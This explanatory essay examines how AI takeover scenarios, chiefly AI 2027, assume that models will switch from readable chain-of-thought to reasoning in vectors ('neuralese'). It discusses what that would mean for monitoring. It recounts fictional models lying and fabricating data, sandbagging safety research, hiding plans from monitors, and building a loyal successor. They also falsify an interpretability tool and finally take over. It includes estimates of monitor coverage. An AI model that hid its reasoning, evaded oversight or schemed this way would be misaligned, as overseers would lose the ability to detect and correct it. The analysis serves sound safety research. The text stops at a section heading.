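# The assumption in AI takeover scenarios that models will stop reasoning in readable text

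## Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors

An AI takeover scenario is a narrative forecast of how advanced AI systems could escape human control. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its models take over more and more of its research. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's newest model stops relying on written notes for its longer reasoning and starts to carry it in long lists of numbers, which its developers cannot read. Several other scenarios assume a similar change. The change matters because current models write out much of their longer reasoning in ordinary language, and developers search that text for signs of deception. Whether the change will happen, when it would happen and what would follow from it are separate questions.

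A scenario forecast describes one path through the future, with dates and numbers, so that readers can see how the parts fit together and later check them against events. Its writers need not think every detail is likely. A story with ten turns, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. *AI 2027* calls its story a best guess and also "one of many possible futures". Its writers' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence was 2027, but their median dates were somewhat later.

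### What happens between one word and the next

A large language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. The model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Engineers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token on the list and picks a token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model then adds that token to its input and runs again.

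Part of each layer works on the current token alone. Another part, attention, can look up the intermediate results (activations) that the model has stored for every earlier token.

A layer runs a huge number of calculations in parallel. But a calculation that needs the result of another has to run after it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, calculates this limit for Qwen3-235B, an unusually deep open model. The model has 94 layers with five consecutive operations in each, or 470 in a row, and a long proof may need far more.

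A reasoning model gets past the limit by writing a chain of thought, a text for its own use, before it answers. Every token of that text goes back into the model's first layer, so the next forward pass can start from where the last one ended.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has two layers, each able to do one arithmetic operation, and the task is to take 8, double it, subtract 5, multiply by 3, add 7, divide by 4 and subtract 6. The first forward pass computes 16 and then 11, and the model writes "11". The second pass starts from the written 11, computes 33 and then 40, and the model writes "40". The third pass computes 10 and then 4, and the model writes "4", which is the answer. Anyone reading the text sees 11, 40 and 4 and can check most of the working.

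Although attention can look up stored activations, the model still has to write the 11 down, because a layer can only look up what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. In the toy model, layer 2 of the second pass can retrieve the 16, since layer 1 produced it. It then has one operation left, so it subtracts 5 and gets 11 again. It can't retrieve the 11 from the first pass because the top layer produced it, and the second pass has no higher layer to look it up. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to change this, states that standard attention never exposes the deeper computation of the preceding token to shallower layers.

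The text bottleneck is that results from late layers can return to early layers only as written tokens, which carry far less information than the vectors from which the model chose them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI safety by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that if a task needs enough sequential reasoning, some of that reasoning must pass through the text. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but only out of habit, and training could remove the habit. Even when the bottleneck forces information into the tokens, they need not mean what a human reader thinks they mean. According to the paper, they stay readable because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words roughly as people do.

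### Three designs that people call neuralese

Neuralese is reasoning that a model carries from step to step in its internal vectors instead of in words. People use the name for at least three designs, which differ greatly in how much readable text they remove.

A model with recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. In the standard version, the output of each loop becomes the input of the next (*Rectified Looped Transformer*, 2026). The usual research example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that loop and two closing layers (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it can use up to 50 loops. At that maximum, its eight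 distinct layers do the sequential work of 2 + 4 × 50 + 2 = 204 layers for each token.

Looping the toy model twice lets it do four operations per token. It reaches 40 before it writes anything and finishes the sum in the next pass, so the text reads 40, 4, and the 11 no longer appears. With three loops, the model would write only the answer.

A looped model therefore still writes a chain of thought, but a reader can't see any steps the model can now complete between one token and the next. How much that matters depends on the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor, in itself, than a 64-layer model run once. That seems right for the plain design, but it fails for a variant that Geiping and colleagues also proposed, in which layers at different depths share their stored activations.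 An early loop on a new token can then use activations that a late loop stored for the previous token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that the unreadable computation in this variant grows with the length of the text, however few loops each token gets.

In **latent chain of thought**, the model uses the final vector of one step as the input of the next, without writing a token in between. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes Coconut, a prototype that researchers at Meta published in 2024, as working this way for a stretch of steps between the question and the answer.

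In the toy model, the first pass produces a vector that encodes 11. That vector goes directly into the second pass, which produces a vector that encodes 40. The third pass takes that vector, and the model writes "4". It makes the same three passes and does the same arithmetic as in the text version, but the only number it writes is the answer. The design doesn't limit the chain to three steps, so it could run for a thousand.

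The question and the answer stay readable, along with whatever researchers can decode from the vectors, though how much that would be is uncertain. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) mention that existing tools for translating internal vectors into likely words might keep a chain of vectors partly intelligible, but in their analysis they assume it is unintelligible.

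*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a hybrid that combines the previous final vector with the token the model has just written and feeds both back. Such a model still produces a complete text, but its reasoning no longer has to pass through that text. The toy model might print "11" at the first step, or it might print "let me see" while the vector carries the 11, and it would get the right sum either way. *AI 2027* describes the same kind of change, in which OpenBrain adds a channel of vectors to the model's written scratchpad.

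**Vector memory.** The third use of the word concerns what a model keeps from one task to the next. Some current systems store memories as text. A model with vector memory would instead save activations and load them later. In *AI 2027*, some of these memory banks last for a single long task, and others are shared by all the agents that work for the same person or company or do the same type of job.

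If the toy model saved the vector for 40 and loaded it a week later, its new chain of thought could begin with "divide by 4" without showing where the 40 came from. So people may be able to read the model's reasoning on each task but not the earlier conclusions it relies on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose when their systems work this way, including whether agents share memories or exchange messages in vectors.

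### Opaque serial depth

The Aether essay reserves the word "neuralese" for long unreadable chains of reasoning, and sets the threshold at 10,000 sequential operations without a passage through text. The forward pass of a current model has roughly 500, so a model that loops its layers twice would not qualify. Others use the word more loosely, and the difference led to a public dispute in September 2026. After a press report that OpenAI's new model Astra used recurrent depth, alarm about neuralese spread among safety researchers, and OpenAI replied that Astra was not a neuralese model (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

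Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it because people can disagree about what counts as a layer in unfamiliar designs, so counting layers gives no clear answer. They break the model's computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers, mark the points where readable text appears, and look for the longest path between two such points. The true depth is the smallest that any reasonably sized circuit for the same computation could achieve. Nobody can calculate that in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds.

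For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, the depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*). The logarithms arise because numbers can be added in pairs, so summing eight numbers takes three rounds and summing sixteen takes only four. Longer texts and wider vectors therefore add little depth, but feeding vectors back adds a great deal.

| Design | Opaque serial depth | Toy model: operations in a row without text |
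|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*), up to a constant | 2 |
| All layers looped *k* times | *k* times as much | 4, with two loops |
| Latent chain of *N* steps | *N* times as much | 6, with three steps |
| Vector memory | No limit set by *L*, *T* and *D* | 2 more each time the model reads the memory and writes a new one |

Memories and messages in text don't add to the depth, however many there are, because each one passes through words. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research have since tightened the rule for what counts as readable. In their version, the tokens must have got their meanings from training on human-made material, and the developer must not have added new symbols or retrained the model to treat the old ones as a code for its internal states. The depth therefore stays the same even if ordinary training gradually turns a chain of thought into gibberish.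 They accept this because they want a figure that a company can work out from the design before it trains anything.

### Monitorability and scheming

A separate property, monitorability, is how well an observer who reads a model's chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. Researchers can test it directly. In one type of test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, experimenters alter the prompt in some runs, and a classifier that sees the chain of thought has to identify those runs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures that are easier to run for two components of monitorability. These are legibility, or whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. The toy model with two loops scores perfectly on legibility, since "40, 4" is easy to follow, but it scores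 worse on coverage than the version that also wrote "11".

The scenario writers worry most about scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers as part of a plan to pursue goals they would not approve of. A model can be dishonest without scheming. *AI 2027* describes a model, Agent-3, that sometimes flatters its users and covers up evidence of failure, but states that it is not scheming against OpenBrain, the company in the story. OpenBrain's staff cannot confirm this, because a model that was plotting against them and waiting for an opportunity could behave the same way.

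A plan to deceive people over weeks or months probably takes many steps of reasoning that depend on one another, and a model subject to the text bottleneck would have to write some of them in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring on this, but they do not treat it as settled. They write that some serious harms may need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work, and that a capable model that knows its chain of thought is being read might learn to disguise what it writes.

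## Why AI 2027 forecasts reasoning in vectors

*AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had correctly predicted the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning in a similar, more quickly written scenario. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

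In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that on the largest questions, such as the dates and whether the AIs turn against people, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in details that it considered individually unlikely. He gave the AIs' exact goals in the story a probability of maybe 10% or 20%. Neuralese is also a detail, but *AI 2027* defends it at more length than most. It has its own technical box, which explains the mechanism, offers a guess about why no leading company was using it, and forecasts when that would change, with a date but no probability.

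### The breakthrough of March 2027

By early 2027 in the story, OpenBrain uses its models mainly to do AI research. Agent-2, which arrives in January, designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts. It is weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running, and only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Thousands of copies work as automated researchers, and in March they help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which it uses in the next model, Agent-3.

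One of these is "neuralese recurrence and memory". *AI 2027* compares a current model to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing thoughts down to keep track of what is going on. That person could slowly solve a mathematics problem this way, but it would be much easier to remember the thoughts directly. The mechanism is a latent chain of thought, made of vectors rather than text, which *AI 2027* illustrates with a diagram from Meta's Coconut paper. OpenBrain keeps the written scratchpad alongside the vectors. Agent-3 also gets vector memory.

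OpenBrain's researchers could previously get a good idea of what a model was thinking by reading its chain of thought. With Agent-3, they must now either study the vectors with their limited interpretability tools or ask Agent-3 to translate and summarise its own thoughts, which means relying on the honesty of the model they are trying to check.

The other breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, has less to do with vectors but also affects how much a model writes. OpenBrain lets Agent-3 spend a lot of computation on a problem, by thinking for longer or consulting other copies, and keeps the best results. It then trains the model to reach those results quickly. In the story, repeating this process compresses long reasoning into single steps, which the model no longer needs to write out. The technique could therefore shorten the readable text even if nobody fed vectors back into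 the model.

### How much more a vector can carry

AI 2027 supports the idea by comparing how much information tokens and vectors can carry. If a model picks each token from a list of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Developers often store each number inside a model in 16 bits, so a token holds about as much information as a single number. The residual stream holds thousands of numbers, so AI 2027 says that passing it back instead of a token could transmit "over 1,000 times more information".

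Take a vector of 8,192 numbers:

- The vector has a capacity of 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits.
- The token has a capacity of 16.6 bits.
- The ratio is 131,072 ÷ 16.6, or about 7,900.

Any vector with more than about 1,040 numbers gives a ratio above 1,000, so as arithmetic the claim is safe, even cautious.

The 7,900 figure is much less reliable as an estimate of useful information. The 131,072 bits are what a computer needs to store the vector exactly. To use all of them, the next forward pass would have to respond in a distinct and helpful way to a change in the last binary digit of any of the 8,192 numbers, and neural networks don't work with anything like that precision. If the next pass could use only one bit from each number, the vector would carry 8,192 usable bits, or about 490 tokens' worth. If it could use 1% of the raw capacity, the vector would carry about 79 tokens' worth. Both would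 still be large advantages over a single token, but much smaller than 7,900.

The 16.6 bits are also a maximum. A token carries that much only if every token in the vocabulary was equally likely, and most words in ordinary text are easier to guess than that. The true figures for both the token and the vector are therefore lower, and nobody can calculate their ratio from the sizes of the vector and the vocabulary.

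The ratio of 1,000 also applies only to information passed from late layers to early ones. AI 2027 acknowledges in the box that attention already gives later forward passes access to the activations of earlier tokens, so a current model retains more information than the person with the notepad.

A model can also use more than one token to write out each result. Matching the full capacity of the 8,192-number vector would take about 7,900 tokens, but hardly any reasoning step would need that many. If a step produces a result that fits into 50 tokens, or 830 bits, feeding back the vector saves about 50 forward passes. For the toy model it would save nothing, since "11" fits into a single token. I expect the largest savings where an intermediate result is hard to put into words, such as a rough sense of which of thirty approaches to a proof look promising and why.

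The calculation gives a reason to think that text slows down some kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show how much better a model would become if it could skip the text. It also has little bearing on oversight, because the danger to monitoring comes from the opaque serial depth, not from the bandwidth that might make a developer want neuralese. A chain of vectors with only 50 numbers each would carry far less information than the one in the box, but it would be just as hard for people to read and could run for just as many steps.

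### Why no leading company had done it by 2025

AI 2027 identified no frontier model from Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic that used the technique in April 2025, although a large advantage should already have led companies to adopt it. Its tentative explanation is that the gain in performance was small compared with the loss of efficiency in training.

The loss comes from the way language models learn from existing text. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model practises predicting the next token in a vast collection of documents. In the box's example, "This is an example", the model has to predict "is" from "This", "an" from "This is", and "example" from "This is an". Because the whole sentence is available from the start, the computer can work on all three predictions at the same time.

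With neuralese, the model can't make all of these predictions at once, because the input for the second prediction includes the final vector from the first, which doesn't exist until the first has gone through all the layers. The third prediction depends on the second in turn, and so on through the document. For a document of 4,000 tokens, the computer must do about 4,000 passes one after another instead of one large pass. The chips that train these models are fast because they do many calculations at once, so much of their capacity would go unused.

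Using the finished model is a different matter, since a model that is writing an answer produces one token at a time anyway. The same goes for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and the developer rewards the successful ones. Reinforcement learning belongs to post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. (Some of the penalty remains even there. A developer normally lets the model write its attempt token by token but then computes the changes to its weights over the finished text in parallel, and vectors that depend on one another complicate this second step.)

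An invented example shows how neuralese could become less of a financial burden as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget. Suppose that neuralese makes training on existing text five times as expensive and doesn't affect the cost of reinforcement learning. If a company spends 90% of its training budget on existing text and 10% on reinforcement learning, a bill of 100 would rise to 450 + 10 = 460. If it spends 40% and 60%, the bill would rise to only 200 + 60 = 260. The company could also avoid the extra expense by pretraining the model in the ordinary way and adding the vectors only for reinforcement learning. But with the 90/10 split, the model would have just a tenth of its training to learn to use them. AI 2027 gives roughly this reason for thinking that adding neuralese in post-training had not yet been worthwhile.

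AI 2027 expects better techniques and a larger share of training spent on post-training to favor reasoning in vectors over text by April 2027. In the scenario, automated researchers develop the better techniques, and post-training grows because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously from January 2027, using reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

The reasoning is sensible, but the box gives no figures for the gain, the penalty or the share of post-training at which neuralese would become worth using, so April 2027 doesn't follow from it. The comparison also leaves out the value of staff being able to read a model's reasoning, both for safety and for finding ordinary mistakes. A company that valued this highly could decline neuralese even after it became the more efficient way to reach a given level of performance. Outside critics have raised further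 doubts about the timing.

### What the writers allow for if the forecast is wrong

The box ends with two qualifications. The first is that something other than reasoning in vectors might have the same effect in the story. Developers might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. Or it might become standard practice to train English chains of thought to look nice, and the AIs might become skilled at passing subtle messages to one another in text that seems harmless to a monitor.

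Unlike neuralese, both substitutes still consist of tokens, so the text bottleneck stays in place and the developer has a complete written record. If researchers later learned the artificial language or found the hidden code, they could go back over months of old transcripts. But people may not realise that the harmless-looking English contains anything to decode, whereas a list of 8,192 numbers is obviously unreadable.

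The second qualification is that the AIs that first automate AI research might still think in English chains of thought that mostly reflect their real reasoning. AI 2027 says misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This matters because OpenBrain's models begin to work against the company later in the scenario.

The qualifications make the scenario less dependent on neuralese than its March chapter suggests. The scenario still works without neuralese if people lose the ability to follow the models' reasoning in some other way. Neuralese also doesn't have to arrive in April 2027, but it or a substitute has to arrive before AI systems take over AI research. Otherwise, the systems that matter most will have done their reasoning in readable text.

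### How the date depends on the pace of research

AI 2027 introduces neuralese after the end of 2026, in the part of its forecast that it describes as much less well grounded. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI systems start to speed up AI research noticeably, and AI 2027 estimates that progress over that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

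*AI 2027* measures the speed-up with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 2 with the latest version of Agent-1, and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much earlier neuralese arrives because of automated research.

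| Period in the story | Multiplier | Months that pass | Months the same progress would take without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | about 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026 | 1.5 to 2 | 12 | 18 to 24 |
| January to March 2027 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 24 | 36 to 42 |

Without help from AI, OpenBrain would reach the same point 12 to 18 months later, between April and October 2028. The delay would probably be a little shorter, because the company would keep buying chips in the meantime and could run more experiments. The scenario's best-known speedups come later, when research runs 4 times as fast with Agent-3, 10 times as fast in June 2027 and about 50 times as fast in September. So the forecast of neuralese depends on a moderate acceleration of research, but not on the explosive one that follows.

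April 2027 was also early by the team's own forecasts. Lifland told Filan that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that Agent-3 reaches in March 2027, was 2030. Moving the story's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team largely kept the original dates.

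Lifland has since described a mistake that affected the months before full coding automation, which is when neuralese appears. In its first timelines model, the team assumed that if AI assistance doubled the speed of research at a given moment, software would improve twice as fast as it had in the past. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so part of the speedup only offsets the added difficulty. In the corrected model, AI assistance has much less effect in this period. The table above is unaffected because it compares research with and without AI at the same stage. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, said it had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the story began.

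The group's recent forecasts are for the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which has to be as useful as thirty copies of every human programmer, each working thirty times as fast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

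Kokotajlo's simplest calculation gives a date of spring 2028 for an automated coder. He estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to programming 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from the summer of 2026.

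The AI Futures Project has also compared events with the scenario and found that reality is moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's speed. It estimates that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In the story, neuralese arrives 24 months after the scenario's publication. At 90% of the story's speed, it would arrive after about 27 months, in the summer of 2027. At 75%, it would arrive after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 60%, a slower pace that Kokotajlo also considers, after 40 months, in August 2028.

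Those dates assume the scenario is unfolding more slowly than written, and the group's updates forecast coding and later milestones, not neuralese. Neuralese could easily arrive on a different schedule. Companies can shift their training towards reinforcement learning without help from automated researchers, which might bring neuralese forward. But the August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and a developer might choose to keep its models' reasoning readable even if that slowed it down.

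Longer timelines also don't make neuralese less likely to arrive before AI research is automated, which is the order the scenario depends on. If automation comes later, human researchers have more time to develop neuralese themselves. On the figures in the table, they would do so without AI help by about October 2028 at the latest. That is close to Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in the spring update and well over a year before Lifland's. This argument assumes that the scenario is right about how much research neuralese takes and that companies want to use it.

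## How the deception in AI 2027 depends on unreadable reasoning

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models reason in vectors from March 2027, and by the end of December people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. Agent-3 isn't scheming against the company. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, goes through much more training, and is scheming by September. OpenBrain's staff find signs of this and describe them in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. In October, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

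AI 2027 has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to models that reason in English. The scenario doesn't rate how much each step relies on neuralese, but its plot and notes give enough detail to judge.

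| Step in the story | Does it need unreadable reasoning? | What readable reasoning would have changed | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 lies in small ways (April 2027) | No | Staff could better judge whether it had become honest or just better at lying | Training that rewards work for looking good |
| Agent-4 acquires goals opposed to OpenBrain's (by September) | No | Staff might notice the change and retrain the model | The same training, given to a model that reasons in English |
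| Agent-4 hides its goals and holds back on some safety research | Largely | Much of the planning would appear in text | Disguised text, or more text than anyone checks |
| The evidence against Agent-4 stays circumstantial | Largely | Staff could quote the plan | Leaders who explain away what the model wrote |
| The committee votes to continue (October) | Partly | Stronger evidence might change two votes, enough to reverse the result | Fear of losing to China |
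| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself (November) | Partly | Agent-4 would have fewer places to hide its work | Research too advanced for people to follow |
| Agent-5 gains power and AI takes over (to 2030) | Hardly | Little, because people can no longer act on what they read | Greater ability, public trust and control of the monitoring |
| Slowdown: staff expose Agent-4 | No, it still reasons in vectors | They might have exposed it sooner | Better interpretability tools |
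| Slowdown: OpenBrain trains a model with the right goals | No, it needs readable reasoning | Nothing, since the new models already reason in text | Another reliable way to see a model's goals |

### Where Agent-4's goals come from

Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain because of what its training rewards, not because it reasons in neuralese. OpenBrain's Spec lists the goals and rules the company wants its models to follow, but training mostly rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow area the graders can't tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the drives that scored best, which AI 2027 sums up as doing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

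That outcome is one guess among several. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, lists six places a model's goals could come from:

- the written Spec
- what the developers intended, where this differs from the Spec
- a distorted version of either
- reward, so that the model's aim becomes scoring well
- proxies, which are things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge, resources and power
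- anything else, such as values absorbed from human writing

The scenario explains the model's misalignment mainly through proxies, such as seeking knowledge and resources. These help with almost any task, so training keeps reinforcing the habit of seeking them. At first the model seeks them in order to be a better assistant. Checking each time whether they serve that purpose takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the check and leaves the habit. One objection is that following the Spec would also earn high rewards, so it isn't clear why the model would learn the proxy instead.

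The argument for reward as the goal is that a model aiming for anything else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and each time training will push it towards aiming for the score. But Kokotajlo points out that people don't generally work like this, except perhaps drug addicts. It's also unclear what such a model would do when it obviously won't receive any reward.

In his example of a distorted goal, the Spec tells a model to act in the best interests of humanity, but nearly all of the model's training consists of technical work for the company. Considering whether that work is good for humanity takes time away from the task. If the model decided that humanity would be better off with slower progress, staff would probably treat this as a bug and keep training. The model therefore learns that the company's work is good for humanity. It still follows the Spec in a sense, but not in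 the way the Spec's writers intended.

None of these arguments depends on whether the model reasons in text or in vectors. The slowdown ending illustrates this with Safer-1, the model that replaces Agent-4. Safer-1 reasons in readable English but is still misaligned (its goals differ from those OpenBrain intended) because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same environment as Agent-4.

Unreadable reasoning could still affect the goals indirectly. In Kokotajlo's description, automated graders score a model's chain of thought as well as its actions against the Spec. Graders that can't follow the thoughts have only the actions to go on. (Scoring the thoughts has its own danger, since it can teach a model to write whatever pleases the grader.)

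Agent-4's goals may also form through the vector memory that its copies share. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the copies go through about a decade's worth of shared history in two months, long enough for new ideas to spread among them and change. The group tries to preserve itself, even though a single copy doesn't mind being shut down. If some of the group's goals form in these exchanges, a memory written in English would have let staff watch that happen.

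Kokotajlo and Lifland also write in the notes that they find it quite plausible that a model like Agent-4 would care about people's wellbeing to some extent. If so, its hidden goal could do much less harm than the one in the story.

### How Agent-4 keeps its goals hidden

OpenBrain has trouble checking its models even before one of them schemes. People need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. Staff catch fewer of these lies as training goes on, but they can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

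A readable chain of thought would help expose Agent-3's deliberate lies. *AI 2027* cites a real case in which OpenAI's researchers caught models cheating a grading system partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. Readable reasoning would be less useful for detecting the rest of Agent-3's dishonesty. The scenario describes Agent-3 as not introspective enough to understand how far it has drifted from the Spec. Agent-3 repeats the company's view of the AI race because training rewarded that view, and a model that does this out of habit has no secret plan for its reasoning to reveal.

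Agent-4 does have a plan, which is to get OpenBrain to trust it with designing Agent-5. It does most of its work well to earn that trust, but holds back on the small part of safety research that might solve the problem or expose it, and on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. To do this, it has to work out which projects threaten it, do worse on them without attracting attention, and keep its explanations consistent for weeks. If Agent-4 had to reason in text, it would probably have to write down some of a plan this long, so neuralese matters more here than anywhere else in the plot. Neuralese also weakens the automated oversight, because Agent-4's vectors are as unintelligible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to people.

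Even if Agent-4 reasoned in readable text, someone would have to read it. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4, it can check a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes. Suppose the monitor reads a random tenth of Agent-4's work sessions and recognises any plotting it sees. If Agent-4 plots in 20 sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it plots in only 5, the chance is 41%. A long scheme is therefore much easier to catch than a short one. But the monitor in the story is weaker than Agent-4 and wouldn't recognise all of its plotting.

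### The evidence before the vote

OpenBrain becomes suspicious. Its staff add random noise to copies of Agent-4, which should make them perform worse. Instead, the copies get better at some safety research tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. The staff also use probes, which are detectors trained to recognise activity inside a model that resembles known examples of bad behaviour. These keep indicating that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover. In separate experiments, the team builds models that deliberately work against people and finds that its methods can't reliably detect or fix them.

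Each of these findings has an innocent explanation. Small changes to a model sometimes improve its results for no known reason. Probes raise false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about takeover as part of its safety research, although the probes also respond during its other work. The experiments show that a scheming model could escape notice, but they don't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

The evidence is all indirect because nobody can read what Agent-4 is thinking. Readable reasoning would have given the staff a chance of finding the plan in the model's own words. Leaders could still have called it a hypothetical or a quirk of training, but that would have been much harder if the plan appeared in dozens of transcripts. Kokotajlo assumes that the people in charge want to believe their model is safe and will do so unless there is conclusive evidence that it isn't. With such leaders, the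 company's response could depend on whether the staff have proof or only strong hints.

The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise, with more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so two changed votes would reverse the result. AI 2027 evidently treats the decision as close on this evidence, so better evidence would plausibly settle it.

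Kokotajlo and Lifland also think it very plausible that a company in OpenBrain's position wouldn't catch the scheming. They don't know how hard a real company would look for it, or how much a model would need to lie to get the successor it wanted. If the company missed the scheming, there would be no memo and no vote, and the outcome would depend even more on the model's reasoning being unreadable.

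### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 starts designing Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-4 can do most of this work openly, because research into giving a successor Agent-4's goals looks very similar to research into giving it the goals in the Spec. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Agent-4 might hide the rest in its unreadable vectors, give misleading explanations, or perhaps hack the servers it runs on. Weaker models still read most of the research and flag some of the lies. The safety team sends more urgent memos, but the company ignores them. By this stage, readable reasoning might only have led to another ignored memo.

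Agent-5 shows how human oversight can fail without neuralese. Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings and rewrites much of itself as computer code, so Agent-5 is in one sense more readable than earlier models. OpenBrain's staff can read all of the code but can't understand it. Requiring models to reason in text wouldn't solve this problem.

The monitoring has also failed. Agent-4 is colluding with its successor, Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the checking because it is cheap to run, but it is far too weak for the job. Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system, including an interpretability tool that passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

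Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful, giving officials excellent advice and designing popular products, and it also does some ordinary lobbying. *AI 2027* claims that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build weapons and robot factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together and which secretly serves their goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

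It waits that long because it has no reason to hurry. Lifland told Filan that the AIs first make sure they could survive without people. He thinks that once misaligned AIs run everything and people defer to them, the outcome is overdetermined and the particular method matters little. Readable reasoning would also matter little by then, because even if someone read Consensus-1's plans in 2029, no army, company or government could stop it. If readable reasoning is going to change the race ending, it has to do so before the end of 2027, and preferably before the October vote.

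### The slowdown ending

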